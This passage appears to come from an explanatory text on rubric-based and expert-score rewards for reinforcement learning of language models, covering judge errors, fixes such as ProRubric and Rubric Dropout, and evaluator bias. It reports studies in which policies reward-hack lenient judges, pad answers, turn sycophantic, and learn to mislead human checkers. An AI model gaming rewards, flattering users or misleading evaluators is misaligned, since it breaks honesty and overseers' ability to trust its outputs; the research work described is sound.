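The savings are provisional for other reasons too. Ye and Benton studied two tasks and ran each method only once or twice, although runs with the same data could differ considerably. In the experiment on plans, the expert and the proxy were both Claude models, which may have made the expert's judgement easier to imitate. A single expert model also applies roughly the same standard throughout. Opus 4.1's repeated scores for one story typically varied by 4 or 5 points out of 100, whereas the three psychiatrists in the mental health study disagreed about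 what makes a good answer. If experts like these gave written reasons, the developer could at least see which standard lies behind each score.

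## Replacing the score with an expert's list of criteria

When the physician explains a score, she reveals her standard only as it applies to that answer. She could instead write the standard down in advance by listing, for each question, what a good answer should contain and avoid, and giving each item a weight. A judge model checks each generated answer against this list, or rubric, and a formula turns the results into a reward. The expert writes each rubric once, and nobody has to weigh up each answer as a whole, as a holistic score requires. Ye and Benton's rubrics were general guides to grading a task, whereas here every question has its own.

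Suppose the physician lists three desired criteria for the warfarin question, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. She also lists one serious error, a claim that paracetamol never affects warfarin, with a weight of −4. The reward is

reward = (weight of desired criteria met + weight of undesired criteria avoided) / total weight

The formula adds the weights without the minus sign, so the total weight is 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14. The table has a new answer, F, which gives the same advice as A but adds the false claim about paracetamol.

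| Generated answer | Advises against ibuprofen (5) | Explains the bleeding risk (3) | Offers another way to treat the pain (2) | Claims paracetamol never affects warfarin (−4) | Reward | HealthBench formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | No | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| F | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.71 | 0.60 |
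| D | No | No | No | No | 0.29 | 0.00 |

C misses the criterion worth 3 but avoids the error, so it scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 14 = 0.79. F contains the error but meets all three desired criteria, so it still scores 10 / 14 = 0.71.

B and C no longer tie, because the physician decided that the reason matters more than the alternative. But D, the dangerous answer, gets 0.29 for avoiding a mistake about a drug it never mentions, and an empty reply would get the same. A gets full marks because the physician forgot to list the warning about regular paracetamol, although she gave A only 8 out of 10.

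The last column subtracts the weight of any error and divides by the weight of the desired criteria alone, which is 10 here. The two formulas always rank answers to the same question in the same order. GRPO also calculates the same advantages from both, because it rescales the rewards within each group. The results differ only if the developer raises negative scores to 0, which gives a harmful answer the same score as a useless one.

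### Who writes the criteria

In *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own list of criteria written by physicians. A language model checks a system's replies against the lists. HealthBench is a benchmark used mainly to compare finished models, but other researchers have also trained models on its criteria.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such lists as the reward for GRPO in medicine and science, with criteria written by language models. It compared two ways of turning a list into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a formula adds up the weights, as in the table. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and gives the answer one score.

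*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reran the explicit version on two small Qwen models, again mostly with criteria written by models. The HealthBench score of the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 26.1 to 31.9, and its average over seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue rose from 39.2 to 45.6. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 44.0 to 50.4. On MedQA, a medical exam with an answer key and no rubric, the smaller model's score fell from 65.2 to 62.6 and the larger model's score hardly changed.

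Models write the criteria mainly to save experts' time. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 12,519 medical questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A physician who needed 15 minutes to write the list for each question would spend about 3,100 hours on them. Grading every answer would take far longer, since the policy wrote about a million during training.

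However, model-written lists can include strange criteria. RubricHub, the dataset that Mahmoud and colleagues used, includes a question about the ages at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires a brief, direct answer, but others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Most of this would not help a parent who wanted to know the age range.

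### A weak judge and a strong judge

A rubric's reward also depends on the judge that applies it. Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model twice with identical settings, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but was not used in training. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92%.

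Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and asked how many of them the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

In medicine, the rate of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one. In science, it rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% under the strong one. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same rise under the weak judge in medicine. These rates are conservative because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it.

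The rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge more, because once the policy runs out of real improvements, the judge's chance errors make up a larger share of the new credits even if their number stays the same. The scores are clearer evidence of exploitation. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising, while the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36.

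HealthBench provides a check with criteria written by physicians and a different model, GPT-4.1, applying them.

| Training step | HealthBench, trained with the weak judge | HealthBench, trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 400 | 0.280 | 0.313 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, but it still finished well above the untrained model. (The paper reports a 25% loss, which doesn't match its own scores.) The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving until about step 350 and then held steady. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the exact timing may be partly chance.

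The panel also consists of language models. To test it, the researchers compared the models' verdicts with those of medical experts on about 3,200 criteria, using macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The strong judge matched the panel members, scoring 80.2 against their 79.7 to 80.9, while the weak judge scored 76.3. Although only about four points separated the two judges, training with them gave very different results. A modest difference in accuracy can matter a great deal because a policy under training gets many chances to find whatever a judge wrongly credits.

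Since it is expensive to have three leading models check every criterion, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how probable it found those answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative and moves towards 0 as the policy, which can't see the rubric, learns to write as it would if it could. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. A developer could therefore use the gap, but not the weak judge's reward, to decide when to stop training.

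In the same test, the panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge raised the score without the rubric only to 0.38. The untrained model could already meet most of the criteria, and its main problem was that it hadn't been given them.

### How judges give credit for missing content

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs and had a language model describe how each one happened. The cases fall into three types of nearly equal size. The examples here apply these types to the warfarin question.

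| Type of failure | Share of wrong credits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction | 36.0% | The criterion requires a warning about bleeding and advice to call the clinic. The answer gives only the warning. |
| Implied content treated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires the answer to explain the risk. The answer only says to avoid ibuprofen, and the judge assumes the reason. |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The criterion requires a statement that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. The answer says that painkillers can have side effects. |

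The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges. Those proportions also changed little during training, so the policy seems to exploit all three kinds more or less equally.

The physician can partly avoid the first type by splitting a criterion such as "warns about bleeding and advises a call to the clinic" in two, so that the judge can't give full credit to an answer that does only half. Shorter criteria don't prevent the other two types, which arise because the judge reads too generously.

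In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested how much this credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion, leaving only general remarks. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, still gave credit in 82.0% and 69.8% of cases. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general remarks and left the required content, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content therefore lowered the credit rate by only 11 points more than deleting the general remarks did.

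In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit.

Sensible criteria written by physicians can still produce a bad reward if the judge misapplies them. Fan and Yoon trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench conversations, using the physicians' criteria and either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The training reward rose with both judges, but a panel of three stronger models gave the policy lower scores.

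### Why judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model

Even a judge that applies the list correctly can reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel of three models chose the better answer twice, once with the rubric and once without it. On the 432 questions that remained after leaving out ties, the panel preferred the trained policy 86% of the time with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model 82% of the time without it.

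When they judged without the rubric, the panel members also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained model | After training with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The contents of the lists may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format, carry 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to check for errors or unwanted content carry 8.6%. Experts can easily list the facts an answer should include, but no one can list every way it might be false, padded or irrelevant. The physician's list for the warfarin question likewise penalises one false claim, about paracetamol, and no others.

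The policy learned to do what the lists rewarded. After training, it met 42.5% of the first group of criteria, up from 27.6%, but its rate on the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers made more claims, including more false ones. The share of claims that were false didn't rise with the rubric score, so the policy seems to have learned to write more rather than become less accurate per claim. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether adding criteria against errors would have prevented the decline.

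The judges without the rubric weren't neutral either, because they were instructed to rate conciseness as one of five qualities and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer with none. Other instructions might have produced a smaller majority for the untrained model, and no physicians compared the two sets of answers. Still, factual correctness and relevance are not matters of taste, and all three panel members rated both lower after training.

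Overall quality fell less after training with the strong judge than with the weak one. On the medical questions, it fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65, respectively. The remaining decline did not show up on HealthBench, which is also a rubric. A developer who tests a rubric-trained policy only against other rubrics may never notice that its answers have become harder to use.

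### Criteria that have to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem more to summing the criteria than to the criteria themselves. When a formula adds up scores on separate criteria, an answer can make up for missing the crucial point by meeting several easy criteria. The study found this incentive in the reward before any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than a paraphrase could change it.

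The study scored policies on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The coverage score uses the list of criteria for each conversation. The appropriateness score uses criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an urgent referral clearly instead of burying it in text. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both appropriateness criteria for that conversation.

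The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Suppose the physician puts the advice against ibuprofen and the reason for it in one group, worth 8. The second group, worth 6, requires the answer to give another way to treat the pain and to make no false claim about paracetamol.

| Generated answer | Reward from separate criteria | Reward from groups |
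|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| F | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| D | 0.29 | 0.00 |

D no longer earns points for avoiding the mistake, and F's good advice about pain can't offset its false claim. The grouping is harsh on C, which gives the right advice but loses all 8 points for omitting the reason. ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group, a sentence describing something that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

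The study trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with several versions of the reward, three times each.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| The same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

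Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that adding up separate criteria causes some of this loss. But the answers from ProRubric's policy were still far less appropriate than the untrained model's, and about three times as long. ProRubric still adds up the scores for its groups, so extra material still raises the total.

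The result in the last row weakens the case for the method most. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score, as in the implicit version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, worked as well as ProRubric in medicine and required no regrouping. That reward is close to a holistic score, with the list as a guide. In science, however, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

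Imitation did better still on this measure. A model that learned to copy the answers supplied with RubricHub scored 66.3 for appropriateness, above the untrained model, and about 35 on HealthBench. But its score fell by 5.7 points on MedQA and by 5.1 on a set of graduate-level science questions.

The harm also depends on the subject. When the criteria were added up separately, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The study gives no firm explanation for the rise in writing. It may be easier to work extra material into a story than into advice for a worried parent.

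### Dropping criteria at random

A policy is graded on the same list every time a question comes up, and many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across questions. If opening with a tidy summary satisfies such a criterion once, it will keep doing so. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes these shortcuts less reliable by leaving out a random share of the criteria at each training step. If one step omits the criterion worth 3 in the warfarin example, C scores 1.00 and B 0.82. Giving a reason adds nothing to the score at that step, but it counts again whenever the criterion is included. All the answers in a GRPO group are graded on the same reduced list, because scores from different lists would not be comparable.

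This adds noise to the reward without changing which answers it favours on average. Most of the noise affects answers whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that the noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than that of broad improvements, but this is an intuition they haven't established.

The policies were trained on RubricHub's criteria with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them on a hard subset of HealthBench and on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions.

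| 8-billion-parameter policy | HealthBench-Hard, best score | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, best score | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria makes the late decline milder but doesn't stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the ResearchQA score still fell by more than 12 points from its best. The best scores with and without dropping are close, so a developer who tests often and stops at the peak would gain little from it. It is more useful to someone who can't test that often. Models trained with 60% of the criteria dropped scored slightly worse on HealthBench-Hard than those trained with none dropped, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered what makes an answer good.

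The gains in medicine may also be partly luck, because Yang, Guo and colleagues ran nearly every configuration only once. They ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped, and it scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so dropout appears clearly beneficial only in the first run. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is less likely to be luck.

Dropping single criteria works less well when criteria overlap. If two criteria both require a warning about bleeding, and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, there is only a 25% chance that both are dropped. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block. This improved the stronger judge's late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across three model sizes and both subjects. This version of the method is more convincing because the gain appeared in all six comparisons.

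### Repairing the list before training

The physician could also look for gaps in her list before the policy learns to exploit them. She might ask a colleague to write the worst answer that still meets every criterion. If he wrote one that repeated F's false claim, or one that buried a correct answer in ten pages, she would know what criterion to add.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this exchange with language models, for rubrics that models also wrote. An attacking model writes an answer that should pass every criterion on the list despite a serious defect. A judge confirms that the answer passes, and another model confirms that the defect is real. A repairing model then rewrites the list until the bad answer fails, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria remain. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without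 an accepted change. In one example, a list for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. The attacker writes an answer that names Paris but says it is in Asia, and the repaired list includes a check for that error.

The researchers tested the lists on nine sets of paired answers, each with a known better answer. Lists straight from a model gave the better answer the higher reward 70.1% of the time, and repaired lists did so 77.1% of the time. Repair helped less when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer (71.7%), or wrote an answer that met the list but wasn't deliberately bad (72.8%). The lists hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one of the benchmarks, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

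Policies trained on the repaired lists came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with policies trained on other model-written lists. The benefit varied a lot. On AlpacaEval, a 3-billion-parameter policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.3% after training on repaired lists and 18.2% after training on unrepaired ones. For the newer Qwen3-4B, the rates were 42.4% and 41.7%.

The repaired lists scored highest on every measure that adjusts for length or style, so padding doesn't explain their advantage. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe this as indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. They didn't follow the policies through training to see whether the answers eventually got worse. Their attacker can find only the defects that its own judge can detect, so a repaired list may still miss an error that only a physician would notice.

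### Checking the content and updating the list

Fan and Yoon's remedy begins with the judge's habit of crediting missing content. Their judge gives three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion. Satisfaction measures whether the answer fulfils the criterion, coverage whether the required content is there, and support whether the evidence backs it up. The lowest of the three becomes the credit:

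credit = minimum of (satisfaction, coverage, support)

Suppose an answer tells the woman that some painkillers interact with blood thinners and that she should choose carefully. A generous judge might give it 0.9 for advising against ibuprofen. But the answer never mentions ibuprofen, so its coverage should be 0, which makes its credit 0 too. The same model gives all three scores, so the check works only if asking directly about missing content produces a more careful reading of the answer.

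MetaRubric also updates the list during training. A fixed list can't anticipate habits that the policy develops later. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues addressed this problem in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) by deriving new criteria from comparisons between answers during training. Fan and Yoon keep the original requirements but change their weights and wording. After each stage, they give more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often, within limits that stop a minor point from outweighing an essential one. A model then proposes clearer wording for ambiguous criteria, such as "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location". Fan and Yoon accept a change only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on separate answers and preserves the original meaning. By the end of training, they had revised 45%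 of the physicians' criteria from HealthBench at least once.

A 4-billion-parameter policy scored 8.8 on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard before training, 10.6 after GRPO with a fixed list and 13.0 with MetaRubric. MetaRubric's score fell by 3.2 points without the updates to wording and weights, and by 1.2 without the checks on coverage and support. On PubMedQA, where the answers are yes, no or maybe, GRPO with a fixed list reached 72.4% and MetaRubric 78.4%. That gain is reassuring because the benchmark has an answer key and doesn't depend on a judge.

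However, changing the algorithm brought a similar improvement. Dr. GRPO, a revised form of GRPO, scored 13.3 on HealthBench-Hard, slightly more than MetaRubric, with the same policy and no updates to the list. MetaRubric scored higher with the other two policies, but by less than a point. Fan and Yoon trained each policy only once per method, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Fan and Yoon also trained a new policy from the beginning on the final, revised list. It scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model and below the 10.6 from ordinary GRPO with a fixed list. They suggest that the sequence of updates matters because each version of the list suits the mistakes the policy is making at the time. If they are right, a developer can't perfect a list once and reuse it, because the list would go out of date as the policy changes, just as the physician's scores do. Someone would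 also have to keep checking that the revisions still match what the physician meant.

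## When the expert's own judgement is too narrow

Even if a reward model predicted the physician's scores perfectly, the policy would learn her mistakes. Stopping training when the scores she gives begin to fall wouldn't help, because they would keep rising.

A narrow evaluator is a person or model that judges only part of what makes an answer good. Every evaluator is narrow to some extent. The practical difficulty is finding out which aspects of quality a particular evaluator misses, and whether training will make the answers worse in those aspects.

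### Field, school, time and taste

Some experts lack knowledge from a neighbouring field. For example, an oncologist reads an answer claiming that a screening test saves lives because 90% of the patients it identifies are alive five years after diagnosis, compared with 40% of those who went to a doctor with symptoms. The figures are correct, and she gives the answer a high score. An epidemiologist would object that they don't show that screening saves lives. A man who is diagnosed after noticing symptoms at 67 and dies at 70 counts as a death within five years. If screening finds the same cancer at 60 and he still dies at 70, he counts as a survivor, even though screening didn't lengthen his life.

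An expert's school of thought can decide the score even when nobody disputes the facts. For example, a man who drinks heavily, but could stop without dangerous withdrawal, asks how to cut down to weekends, and the model gives him a plan. One psychiatrist gives the plan a 3 because she thinks only abstinence lasts. Another gives it an 8 because he thinks demanding abstinence drives people away from treatment. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) describes a similar division among three psychiatrists who scored chatbot answers about mental health. The researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, whose ratings of safety, empathy and correctness also split almost evenly.

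Lack of time can make an expert's judgement too narrow even within her own field. Suppose a reply to the woman on warfarin recommends an anti-inflammatory gel and cites a trial that found no extra bleeding. The reply quotes the result accurately, but the trial excluded everyone who took a blood thinner. The physician would notice the exclusion if she read the methods section, but with five minutes per answer, she only has time to check that the journal is respectable and the figure is correct.

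Experts may favour answers that are long, polished or confident, however much time they have to score them. This bias is hard to notice in oneself because it often starts as a sensible habit. Colleagues who speak confidently about a skin condition usually know it well, but a language model can sound equally sure whether it is right or wrong. When asked about a photograph of a mole, a model that writes "this is benign" may sound more expert than one that explains what a photograph can't show.

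### What half a point for confidence does

Suppose the expert unknowingly adds half a point for each unit of confident tone, on a scale from 0 to 5:

expert score = true quality + 0.5 × tone

| Generated answer | True quality | Tone | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Confident but flawed | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |

Training favours the flawed answer. If the starting model writes each answer half the time, the exact formula for the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence gives these results:

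| Policy | Share of flawed answers | Average expert score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 7.25 | 6.00 |
| Trained with β = 2 | 56% | 7.28 | 5.88 |
| Trained with β = 0.5 | 73% | 7.37 | 5.54 |

The developer sees only the middle column, the expert's average score, which improves. GRPO would strengthen the push, because it rescales the half-point gap to advantages of +1 and −1.

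An answer that was both sound and confident would score 9.5, so the bias does little harm if the policy can easily write such answers. It does more harm when a confident tone is easier to produce than a correct answer, or when it requires leaving out a true warning. Once every answer has a tone of 5, tone no longer affects which answer wins, and training favours quality again. By then, though, the patient can't use a confident tone to judge whether she can rely on an answer.

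### Confidence, agreement and persuasion

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how tone affects people's judgement of facts. The researchers had language models write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries in a normal, cautious or assertive tone. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers then carefully checked a subset themselves.

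| Tone | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, the crowdworkers reported fewer errors, while the researchers found more. The researchers' percentages suggest that they checked only 50 to 60 answers in each tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But the gap between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

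The crowdworkers' instructions told them to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but at the study's rates of pay they typically spent less than three minutes checking a pair of answers. Hosking and colleagues also found that crowdworkers were more likely to call an answer factually wrong when it belonged to a different question, although its facts were no worse. A bad overall impression of the answer affected their judgement of its accuracy, so splitting a score into separate criteria won't fully remove a preference for surface features.

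Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality score. Confident answers may also be better on average, so a developer who subtracts the whole effect of assertiveness could remove some credit for knowledge.

Agreeing with the reader can raise an answer's score, as sounding confident can. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, then used a statistical model to predict from those features which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred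 by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

They then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. For each, they compared a correct explanation with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, chosen as the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used in training Claude 2 usually scored the explanation higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. When the truthful answer corrected the user without giving reasons, the false answer scored higher 95% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't experts, had no internet access, and didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so they chose false answers because they were persuaded, not because they were flattered.

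Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a model affects the people who check its outputs. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with answer keys: answering a question about a long passage and arguing for the answer, and writing a program. People then had three minutes to judge whether a reading answer was correct, or ten minutes for a program.

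| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

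Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After the model was trained with the reward in the first row, people misjudged 58.5% of its outputs, more than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the starting model's (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become careless.

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's attempt passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

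The reward model in the first row learned from people who had no time limit, yet training with it still produced answers that fooled people in a hurry. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. So most of the damage came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### How strong is the liking for agreement?

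Studies from 2026 suggest that people's preference for agreement is weaker, and depends more on the setting, than the early experiments indicated. Users are often right, so a count of agreeable answers can't show that scorers reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a judge assess both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. On test items, the judge matched people's verdicts about 92% of the time.

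They applied the judge to three human preference datasets. Each number below is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| Source of preferences | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data from the 2023 study | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
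| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. In the Anthropic data, people favoured agreement more when the user had the facts right than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena's voters did the opposite, and a policy trained on their votes could learn to support a user who has treated someone badly.

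Chatbot Arena's voters pick the answer they personally like. The Community Alignment annotators came from five countries and took part in a project about differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think these roles explain some of the contrast. The collections also contain different questions and answers, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the choice of people matters.

A judge can be narrow in the same way. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that de-emphasised those values. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this problem, and values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Still, an expert could easily put "is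 supportive" on a rubric without intending to reward agreement with a mistake.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, questioned whether scoring is the main source of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, using copies saved after each stage of training. After imitation training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest later rise, from 81.8% to 93.5% on a test of political and philosophical opinions, came in a final stage whose rewards came from automatic checks.

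These models learned preferences through DPO or a similar method. The results may differ when a policy trains for a long time against a reward model, as in the experiments on persuasion. Sharma and colleagues also noticed that sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. They argued that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, but theirs didn't. An expert who never rewards flattery can therefore still do harm by overlooking it, because the model keeps the flattery it learned from imitation.

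### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience shows the effect of a narrow reward on a released product. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made a model more sycophantic. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, the company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also mentioned changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations.

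Adding a useful signal to the primary reward can reverse a preference. Suppose a candid answer scores 7 on the primary reward and 4 on users' clicks, while a flattering one scores 5 and 8. If the scores are added, the flattering answer ranks higher, 13 to 11.

| Weight on users' clicks | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| 40% | 5.8 | 6.2 |

The candid answer still wins at a weight of 20% but loses at 40%, with both sets of scores unchanged. OpenAI hasn't said what weights it used.

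Before a release, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model to see how it behaves. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none of them explicitly named sycophancy. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response and later called that the wrong decision.

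OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A click records how a person feels on reading an answer, so it can't show whether they regret following the advice a month later.

### Would real experts avoid the problem?

Most of the people in these experiments lacked specialist knowledge, time or both. Paying physicians to score the answers would avoid the problem only if they detected the errors, they had enough time to do so, and training didn't steer the policy towards the errors they still missed.

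The tone experiment gives some support to the premise that experts detect errors. In assertive answers, the researchers found 11 times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers did. But an expert has this advantage only within her field, as with the oncologist. She may also notice a fault but give it little weight in her overall score.

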